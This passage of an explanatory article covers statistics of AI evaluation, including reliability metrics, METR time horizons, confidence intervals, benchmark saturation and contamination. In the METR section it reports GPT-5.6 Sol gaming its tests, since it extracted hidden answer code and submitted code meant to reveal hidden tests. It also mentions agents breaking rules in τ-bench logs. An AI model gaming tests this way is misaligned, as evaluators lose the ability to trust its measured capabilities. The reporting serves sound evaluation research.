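An evaluator can write several prompts that mean the same thing, rather than repeating one prompt, and report the best, average or worst score among them. The two ways to do this can give very different results.

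Suppose a model answers ten questions under two different prompts. It gets the first two questions wrong with one prompt and the third and fourth wrong with the other, so its best and worst prompts both score 80%. But if the evaluator takes the worst result for each question, the score is 60%, because the model answers only six questions correctly under both prompts. Taking the best result for each question gives 100%, because it answers every question correctly under at least one. Anyone who reports a "worst-prompt score" should therefore state whether the evaluator chose one prompt for the whole test or chose separately for each question.

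The score from the best prompt has the same weakness as pass@k, since a user doesn't know in advance which wording will work. The average score over realistic wordings is a better guide to ordinary use.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. One long question about the population of a capital city became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". They then divided the accuracy on the reworded tasks by the accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. This measures the average loss from rewording, so it doesn't show whether accuracy was much lower on one wording than on the rest.

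Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. On the open web, a small misunderstanding can lead the agent to run a different search, and the error grows with each step.

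### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

The rewording test was part of a larger study at Princeton University, which Rabanser and colleagues first circulated in February 2026. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The study left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

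Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where the model allowed it, Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so that any variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. In other runs they made tools fail 20% of the time or changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work, and had a language model search the logs for cases where an agent broke a rule.

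From this they calculated 12 metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One of them, outcome consistency, uses the same repeated attempts as pass^k. For a task with success rate p, it is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and the score for a benchmark is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves gets 1, and so does a task that it always fails. A task that it solves half the time gets 0. Model A in the example above would score 0.68 and Model B 0.04.

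Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. They imagine two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One puts a file in the wrong folder when it fails, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. Mean success and pass^k don't measure this difference, so a claim about unsupervised work needs to cover how bad the failures are as well as how often they happen.

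Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents handled tool failures well, and recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate. But results still varied between attempts, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial.

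The project's detailed results for two OpenAI models make the conclusion look less straightforward. These results are in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

| τ-bench airline, 26 tasks | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
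| Accuracy kept after rewording | 87.2% | 100% |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Attempts with no broken rule | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Accuracy rose by 19 points while outcome consistency hardly changed, which seems to confirm the finding. However, the percentages fit three attempts per task, or 78 in total, rather than the five described in the paper. If so, GPT-5.2 had the same outcome on all three attempts for 20 of the 26 tasks, and GPT-5.5 for 21.

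Many of GPT-5.2's consistent results were consistent failures, though. By the same arithmetic, it succeeded on all three attempts at 12 or 13 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so at 18 or 19. Pass^3 therefore rose from about 48% to about 71%, a large improvement for anyone who needs the agent to get a task right every time. Outcome consistency doesn't reflect this improvement because Rabanser and colleagues designed it to measure reliability independently of accuracy. "Reliability has barely improved" is a fair summary of the results on that measure, but it doesn't mean that agents fail repeated attempts as often as they used to.

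If the model that judged the logs was right, GPT-5.5, the more accurate model, broke a rule on five of its 78 attempts and GPT-5.2 on four. A difference of one is no evidence that GPT-5.5 is less safe, but these results give no sign that it was safer either.

Rabanser and colleagues also note that they used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and that other scaffolds might give different results. Setting the temperature to 0 may also make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. In response to the objection that reliability will improve on its own as models get better, they agree that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but say current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. While agents still make mistakes, it matters whether an agent fails on a known set of tasks, which a company can avoid giving it, or on different ones each time. They partly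 accept another objection, that consistency is not always desirable, for instance in a brainstorming tool meant to produce different ideas each time.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (31 March 2026) draws on an earlier version of the study, with 14 models. It criticizes NIST's draft guidance for treating the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It recommends that repeated attempts be a basic requirement and that evaluators publish the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average. It also recommends that claims specify whether a person will check the agent's work, because an agent with 90% accuracy may be a useful assistant but unfit to work alone.

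According to the comment, evaluators should not present a single run as proof of reliable capability. That is right for typical and worst-case claims, but a best-case claim needs only one genuine success. The comment uses the group's own data, so it does not independently support the study. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, 2026) makes a similar case for measuring reliability alongside capability, based on separate tests of ten models on long tasks.

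### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the 50% horizon, the figure people usually quote, doesn't measure how long the model can work without stopping.

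A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and the horizon is much shorter at higher rates. On METR's original set of tasks, which it later revised, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Someone who hears only that the model "can do five-hour tasks" may expect to be able to hand it most of an afternoon's work.

METR fits a curve that relates success rate to the logarithm of task length. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 would put its 90% horizon at about 7 minutes and its 99% horizon at about 7 seconds. The 99% figure is hard to believe, since the model can dependably do many tasks that take a person longer. Testing high success rates directly is better than extrapolating them from a curve fitted to a wide range of tasks.

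The 80% horizon is not a worst-case figure either, because it averages over tasks of a given length. The model may never complete some of those tasks.

### The three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different 50% horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, based on the same attempts and differing only in how METR scored those in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to score better without solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it included code designed to reveal the hidden tests in its intermediate submissions. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same kind of scaffold.

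| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure equals almost seven weeks of full-time work for a person. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

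Counting cheating as failure shows how Sol performed within the rules when it was free to break them. But Sol may have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, so 11.3 hours is a poor guide to the best case. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with software work it didn't do. Finding a way around the rules is also an ability, and it matters to anyone assessing security risks, but it shouldn't be measured in hours of software work.

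Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. Leaving them out could also make Sol look better than it was, if it cheated mostly on tasks that it could not otherwise solve.

METR does not consider any of the three results a robust measurement. It also says that task wording and scaffold instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have changed all three results. An article that said "GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11 hours" would repeat the result of METR's standard calculation but omit that METR does not consider it robust.

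METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and that it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. So although METR ran the time-horizon test itself, its overall judgement was not fully independent.

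### Choosing the best result in private

Pass@k openly reports a best case, since k is the number of attempts the model had. A developer can get the same advantage without disclosing it by running a test many times, or testing many versions of a model, and publishing only the highest score, which looks like an average success rate.

Chance alone can make a model's best result noticeably higher than its typical one. Suppose a model averages 70%, and its scores on repeated runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will average about 73%, and the best of 100 about 75%.

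*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates ratings from the votes with a statistical model that assumes an unbiased sample. According to the paper, a small group of favoured developers could test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries during the period studied.

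In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of head-to-head votes. The increase depends on how much the simulated variants differ, so it can't be subtracted from a real rating as a correction. The researchers also submitted several variants to the live site, and choosing the best one again raised the score, even when the underlying models were identical.

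LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that it invites every developer to submit more models for testing and that a developer is not unfairly disadvantaged when another chooses to submit more. This answers the complaint about access but leaves the statistical problem, because the best of ten scores would still be too high if every developer could test ten variants. Testing variants privately is harmless if the developer releases the winner and the site then rates it from new votes alone, since the lucky votes that helped it win no longer count.

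Sometimes the public cannot use the variant that scored well. Geeky Gadgets recounts that Meta's Llama 4 did very well on LMArena with one such variant, which had been specially tuned. Meta responded that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was optimised for conversation. Its launch announcement had described the entry as an experimental chat version. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters, and it tightened its rules. Like Astra's ExploitBench score without safeguards, the result was weak evidence about the version that people could use.

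Anyone who publishes a score should also report how many variants and runs were tested, and whether the public can use the winning version. Computer manufacturers have a related convention of publishing separate "base" and "peak" results. If a developer picks the best of several runs, the average of all of them is a fairer figure for typical use.

Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report, which is harder for readers to detect because every published score may be accurate. If two equally capable models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each should lead on about ten. Each developer could then publish a table in which its own model has the higher score in every row.

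## Sampling error and saturated benchmarks

Two equally capable models can each lead on 10 of 20 benchmarks because each benchmark has a limited number of items, some of which happen to suit one model better. The standard error describes how far a score typically differs from its true value because of this chance variation. Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came without a standard error, but a reader can often estimate it roughly from the score and the number of items.

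### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model would solve a proportion *p* of all olympiad problems. An evaluator picks *n* of them at random and gives the model one attempt at each. Each item earns 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so the average result is *p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

If the results on different items are independent, their variances add up, so the total number of correct answers has a variance of n × p(1 − p). Dividing the total by *n* to get the score divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

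SE = √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

Since nobody knows *p*, evaluators use the observed score in its place. For a model that solves 90 of 100 problems, the standard error is 3 percentage points. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 96%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many problems.

Benchmark questions are often not independent. A reading test may ask five questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all five wrong. In the extreme case, 500 questions on 100 passages contain no more information than 100 questions, and the true standard error is 2.2 times what the formula for independent questions gives. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for such tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model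 Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which multiplies the distances from the average score for every pair of questions in the same group and adds the products to the variance. The standard error grows if questions in a group tend to go right or wrong together.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests how language models reason in strategic games. Many of its trials shared a prompt and a game, and intervals that accounted for this were typically about four times as wide as those that did not. Published error bars may therefore be too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small. If so, a published margin of ±2 points should be between ±3.3 and ±5.

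### Comparing two models

The variance of a difference between two scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. If the models answered different sets of items, the covariance is zero, and the standard error of the difference is the square root of SE(A)² + SE(B)². Suppose Model A scores 90% and Model B scores 87% on different sets of 500 items. The standard error of the difference is 2.0 points, so the interval runs from about −1 to +7 points, and the evaluator can't rule out that the models are equally good.

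If both models answered the same 500 items, the evaluator can compare them item by item:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 425 items | 25 items |
| Model A wrong | 10 items | 40 items |

Subtracting B's result from A's on each item gives +1 for 25 items, −1 for 10 and 0 for the other 465. These differences average 3 points, as before, but their variance is only 0.069. The paired standard error is √(0.069 ÷ 500), or 1.2 points. The interval is now about 0.7 to 5.3 points, so model A is probably better.

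Pairing helps because both models tend to do worse on the same items. A sample that happens to contain more difficult items lowers both scores, and this shared drop cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. If the models' results were unrelated, pairing would not help.

This calculation needs the item-by-item results, which developers often don't publish. Someone who has only the averages, 90% and 87%, must use the wider interval. Miller therefore suggests that developers publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. Checking whether the models' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute. In this example they overlap, at 87–93% and 84–90%, although the paired comparison favours Model A.

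Comparing many models on a leaderboard also makes it more likely that some differences will be significant by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would on average differ significantly at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every pair, including those the user does not plan to report.

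Detecting small differences also requires very large tests. If two models disagree on 7% of items, as in the example, an evaluator needs about 5,500 items for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one percentage point, but the science benchmark GPQA Diamond has only 198.

### Three successes in ten, then six

Tests of long tasks often consist of only a few attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. A newer version then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's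 *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

The success rate appears to have doubled. With so few attempts, however, the ordinary interval is unreliable, especially near 0% or 100%. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, describes a model that succeeds on 180 of 180 items. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods, such as the Wilson interval, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The Wilson interval for the same model runs from 97.9% to 100%.

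The Wilson method considers every possible true success rate and keeps those for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors. It calculates each standard error from the true rate under consideration, so a perfect result does not reduce the error to zero. With an observed rate *p* and z = 1.96, the limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

The interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. A matching interval for the difference runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. If the two versions were equally good and succeeded 9 times in 20 attempts between them, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

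Other results make an improvement more likely. In AISI's earlier test, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines several cyber benchmarks on a common scale and finds the April version of Mythos Preview much stronger than an early one. The newer version is probably better, but the two sets of ten attempts leave the size of the gain very uncertain.

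GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that the two models are equally likely to succeed, since either one's true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than that trend predicted, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

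Counting completed steps gives more information per attempt than counting only full completions. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But ten attempts at 32 steps are not 320 independent tests, because a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps.

Small samples are especially unreliable as evidence that a model can't do something. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 28%. The first failure on Cooling Tower was also weak evidence because Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the simulated network. AISI warned at the time that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

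One success was enough to show that Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones. AISI described the model as "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. AISI also noted that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show whether the model could break into a well-defended company.

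### These items, or others like them

A hundred more attempts at The Last Ones would give a much better estimate of the success rate on that network, but little evidence of how often the model succeeds on other networks. The success rate on one network corresponds to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, and the rate across similar networks to what it calls generalised accuracy.

The two kinds of accuracy need different standard errors. An item's results can vary from one attempt to the next, and success rates can vary from item to item. Let *W* be the average variance between attempts at the same item, and *B* the variance of the true success rates across items. With *n* items and *k* attempts at each:

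SE of benchmark accuracy = √( W ÷ (n × k) )

SE of generalised accuracy = √( (B + W ÷ k) ÷ n )

More attempts reduce only the part of the error that comes from *W*. More items reduce both. The effect is easy to see with the two imaginary models that each got 360 of 400 attempts right, with four attempts at each of 100 olympiad problems:

| | Solves 90 problems every time, 10 never | Solves every problem nine times in ten |
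|---|---|---|
| Variance between items (*B*) | 0.09 | 0 |
| Variance between attempts (*W*) | 0 | 0.09 |
| SE of benchmark accuracy | 0 points | 1.5 points |
| SE of generalised accuracy | 3 points | 1.5 points |

The first model would score exactly 90% on these problems every time, but another 100 problems might include more or fewer that it can't solve. An evaluator who treated all 400 attempts as independent would get a standard error of 1.5 points for both models, which is half the correct figure for the first model's generalised accuracy.

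Real models fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, but the last five runs add almost no information for tasks that GPT-5 always solves or always fails.

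NIST tested the distinction on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, explains that the usual method calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of items. The resulting interval is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it allows for a new draw of items when the items are fixed.

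NIST also used generalised linear mixed models, which are already common in other fields. The simplest form predicts the chance of a correct answer from the language model's ability and the item's difficulty, and estimates both from all the results together. This method gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy with narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and a poor fit may indicate faults in the benchmark.

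The choice can change a published conclusion, because some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalised accuracy. The results would then support the claim that Model A did better than Model B on GPQA Diamond, but not the claim that Model A is better at questions of this kind. NIST also found that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, so a science test with a different mix of subjects could produce quite different scores.

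Generalised accuracy still covers only items like those in the benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* stresses that more items and narrower intervals can't show whether the benchmark measures the intended skill. Its hypothetical example is a coding test with very stable scores, whose items come from a popular tutorial site that the top models saw in training. Running the test again would confirm the ranking without showing which model is better at coding.

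### Measuring saturation

As models improve, their scores on a fixed test tend to converge until the differences are smaller than the sampling error. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the benchmark's ceiling. They call it stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling. The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance, since a benchmark can still separate models that all do better than people.

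To measure saturation, they take the highest score on a leaderboard, *s₁*, and the fifth highest, *s₅*. They calculate

SE of the gap = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ n^α )

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE of the gap

S = exp(−R²)

The index *S* is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score, and approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when *S* is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

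With α = 1, the first formula is the ordinary standard error for two separate samples. The study uses α = 0.5 by default, which replaces the number of items with its square root, to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating the results. Its benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With this default, MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, counts as about 22 items. Its top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives *R* = 0.30 and *S* = 0.92.

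Akhtar and colleagues found candidate benchmarks in 61 model reports from major developers and in widely cited papers. They excluded those that use images, lack a clear scoring procedure or have no adequate leaderboard, and added others to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers then recorded the scores and properties of the final 60.

Of these, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of the 29 reached 0.9. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a joint analysis. Benchmarks with more citations were also more saturated, but not after adjustment for age.

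The finding on test size follows partly from how the index is defined. If the scores stay the same, a larger *n* always gives a smaller standard error, a larger *R* and a lower *S*. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, but this can be shown without data on 60 benchmarks.

Developers sometimes keep test items private, hoping the benchmark will stay useful longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four had been saturated, the Wilson interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks in general would have been 15% to 85%, which is far too wide to rule out a substantial benefit from secrecy.

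Expert-written benchmarks appeared to take longer to saturate than others of similar age, though the groups differed enough in age to make this uncertain. The 40 benchmarks with known faults, such as wrong answers or leaked items, were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also about 20 months older on average. The data can't show whether the faults helped models reach high scores or researchers had more time to find faults in older tests.

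### How far to trust the index

The value of *S* depends heavily on α. Suppose the first model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on a benchmark of 500 items:

| | Default (α = 0.5) | Full test size (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of items | 22 | 500 |
| Standard error of the gap | 7.1 points | 1.5 points |
| *R* | 0.28 | 1.33 |
| *S* | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Label | Very high | Low |

*R* is below 1.96 in both columns, so the two models are statistically indistinguishable by the paper's own test, yet the second column is labeled "low". An *R* of 1.96 corresponds to an *S* of about 0.02, so a benchmark can fall in the "low" range even though its top models are too close to separate.

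Akhtar and colleagues tested other settings. The order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with rank correlations around 0.9, but with α = 1 only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label. Since the full test size always gives a lower *S*, fewer than 29 benchmarks might have reached 0.7. The claim that "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" therefore depends on the default setting, and the ranking of benchmarks is more reliable than the count of saturated ones.

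The default setting can also hide clear differences. The top five models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, spanned 11.4 points. The index gives *R* = 1.23 and *S* = 0.22, so by the 1.96 rule these models are indistinguishable too. When the standard error is calculated from all 2,500 questions, the gap is almost nine standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues rightly conclude that the benchmark still separates models, but their standard error doesn't support that conclusion.

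Using the full test size would create a different problem. The first and fifth models have the highest and lowest scores of the five, so some gap between them is likely even if all five are equally good. If their scores vary independently, the gap will average about 1.6 standard errors, and an *R* of 1.6 gives an *S* of only about 0.07. The gap would usually be smaller on a shared set of items, because the models' scores tend to rise and fall together.

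The formula also leaves out that shared variation, because leaderboards rarely include item-by-item results. The first and fifth models, at 95% and 93%, might differ on only 20 of the 500 items, with the first correct on 15 of those and the fifth correct on the other five. A paired comparison would then give a range of 0.3 to 3.7 points for the difference, enough to conclude that the first model is probably better. Someone with the full results may therefore still be able to tell models apart on a benchmark that looks saturated on a leaderboard.

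The index also cannot show whether models have reached a benchmark's ceiling or levelled off at similar scores below it. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so *S* measures only how close together the models' scores are. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99, higher than MATH-500, although the best models scored only about 79% on it. LiveBench fits the paper's definition of a stagnated benchmark, but it is in the "very high" saturation group. A better model or better elicitation may spread the scores out again.

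### What a near-ceiling score supports

A score of 99.2% on MATH-500 means the model solved 496 of the 500 problems. The Wilson interval is 98.0% to 99.7%, so if the problems are a fair sample and the model did not learn the answers in training, it can solve nearly all problems of this kind. As Akhtar and colleagues point out, saturation is good news when a valid test covers a clearly defined task, because it means several models can now do that task.

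Those models may still differ in capability. A 12-year-old and an engineer might both get full marks on a multiplication test, even though the engineer knows more mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 may show the same effect. With its memory features on, Astra scored close to 100% at every effort level, which left almost no room for extra reasoning to raise the score. Effort might still matter on harder games.

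Near the ceiling, only a few items can separate the best models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a simple model in which an item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems. The best systems all solve the easier items and all fail the much harder ones, so neither kind helps to rank them. In the example with scores of 95% and 93%, the whole difference comes from 20 items, and the other 480 could be removed without changing which model is ahead. A few errors in the answer key could reverse the order.

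Esposito and Zhang argue that replacing the exhausted items becomes more expensive as AI systems improve, because fewer people can write hard enough questions. But they assume this in their model, and their supporting data on expert pay come from a single company's platform.

A near-ceiling score also doesn't show the limit of a model's ability, because the model might have solved much harder items. This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, where a developer may want to argue that a model is no more capable than the last one. A test that both models fully pass can't support that argument. AISI expects simulated networks without defences to become too easy to tell the most capable models apart, and plans to add active monitoring and incident response.

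### Results at the edge of a test's range

The length of METR's longest tasks limits the time horizons it can measure, even though the scale has no fixed maximum like 100%. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the test take a person 16 hours or more. METR called the result the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, and does not give precise estimates above that level.

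With few long tasks, the sampling error is large, because one more success or failure can noticeably shift the fitted curve. If the model succeeds on more than half of even the longest tasks, the curve reaches 50% beyond them, and the estimated horizon depends on the shape METR assumed for the curve. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

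New long tasks are hard to make. METR bases task lengths mainly on how long skilled people take to complete them, and one participant in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that fewer people can complete tasks as they get longer. The participant also doubts that a 16-hour task is much different from two eight-hour tasks joined together. If that is right, longer tasks would not necessarily be harder in the way the time horizon implies.

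Reports should give the figure for Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", because METR's tasks can't measure how much higher it might be. But "at least" accounts only for the limited range of the test, not for sampling error. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the true horizon could also be well under 16. Reports should include this interval so that readers don't mistake 16 hours for a guaranteed minimum.

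METR says its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but not well enough for precise comparisons. *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which makes the error in comparing them somewhat smaller than their separate intervals suggest. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

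Treating "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 hours causes further errors. A forecaster who plots 16 hours as an ordinary data point will probably underestimate progress if the true figure is much higher. If the next model also gets "at least 16 hours", progress will seem to have stopped, even if that model can complete tasks several times as long.

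## Contamination and answers found during the test

Adding more items or attempts can't correct for contamination, which occurs when a model is trained on a benchmark's items, answers or close copies of them. An agent with internet access can also find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this search-time contamination.

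### Four routes to the answers

Developers train models on text from the public web, so a page that lists olympiad problems with their solutions may end up in the training data. Bean and colleagues expect this to happen even when developers act in good faith. A page may also contain a paraphrase or translation of a problem. Its wording then differs from the benchmark's, but a model that has learned the solution can still reuse it.

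A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on problems in the same format as the test or on the sources the test items came from, even if the model never sees the items themselves. Training on thousands of olympiad-style problems teaches a model some mathematics, but it may improve the olympiad score more than the model's performance on other mathematics. Choosing between versions of a model by their benchmark scores has a similar effect. Bean and colleagues warn that a field can overfit to a popular test this way, because researchers keep the methods that do well on it.

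Finally, an agent may look up the answer during the test, either on the web or in files left in the test environment. A private test set blocks only some of these routes:

| Route | Example | Does a private test set prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact items in training | The training data includes a web page with the problems and solutions | Yes, as long as the items stay private |
| Paraphrases or translations | A forum user rewords a problem and posts the solution | Yes, if the items are original; no, if the writers adapted published ones |
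| Format or source material | The developer trains on thousands of similar problems | No |
| Lookup during the test | The agent finds the solution online or in the test files | Only if the solution is nowhere the agent can reach |

### Searching for traces of training

To check for text overlap, a developer cuts each test item into short runs of words, searches the training data for the same runs, and flags items with many matches. Outsiders can rarely do this because they don't have the training data. The search misses paraphrases and translations, and it can wrongly flag an item because it contains stock phrases. Some developers compare embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. This can catch a reworded item, but it may also flag a problem that is merely similar.

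Finding test problems in the training data also doesn't show that they changed the score. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested the Llemma models, whose developers had published the training data and found a few GSM8K problems in it. The models did about as well on new problems of the same kind. By contrast, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that a study of two coding benchmarks found gaps of 32–62.5% between performance on the items most and least similar to the training data. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, since problems that resemble a lot of public code may also be easier.

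An evaluator without the training data can show a model the first half of an item and ask it to continue. If the model reproduces wording that it could hardly have guessed, it has probably seen the item. For models that reveal their word probabilities, the evaluator can instead measure how predictable the model finds the text:

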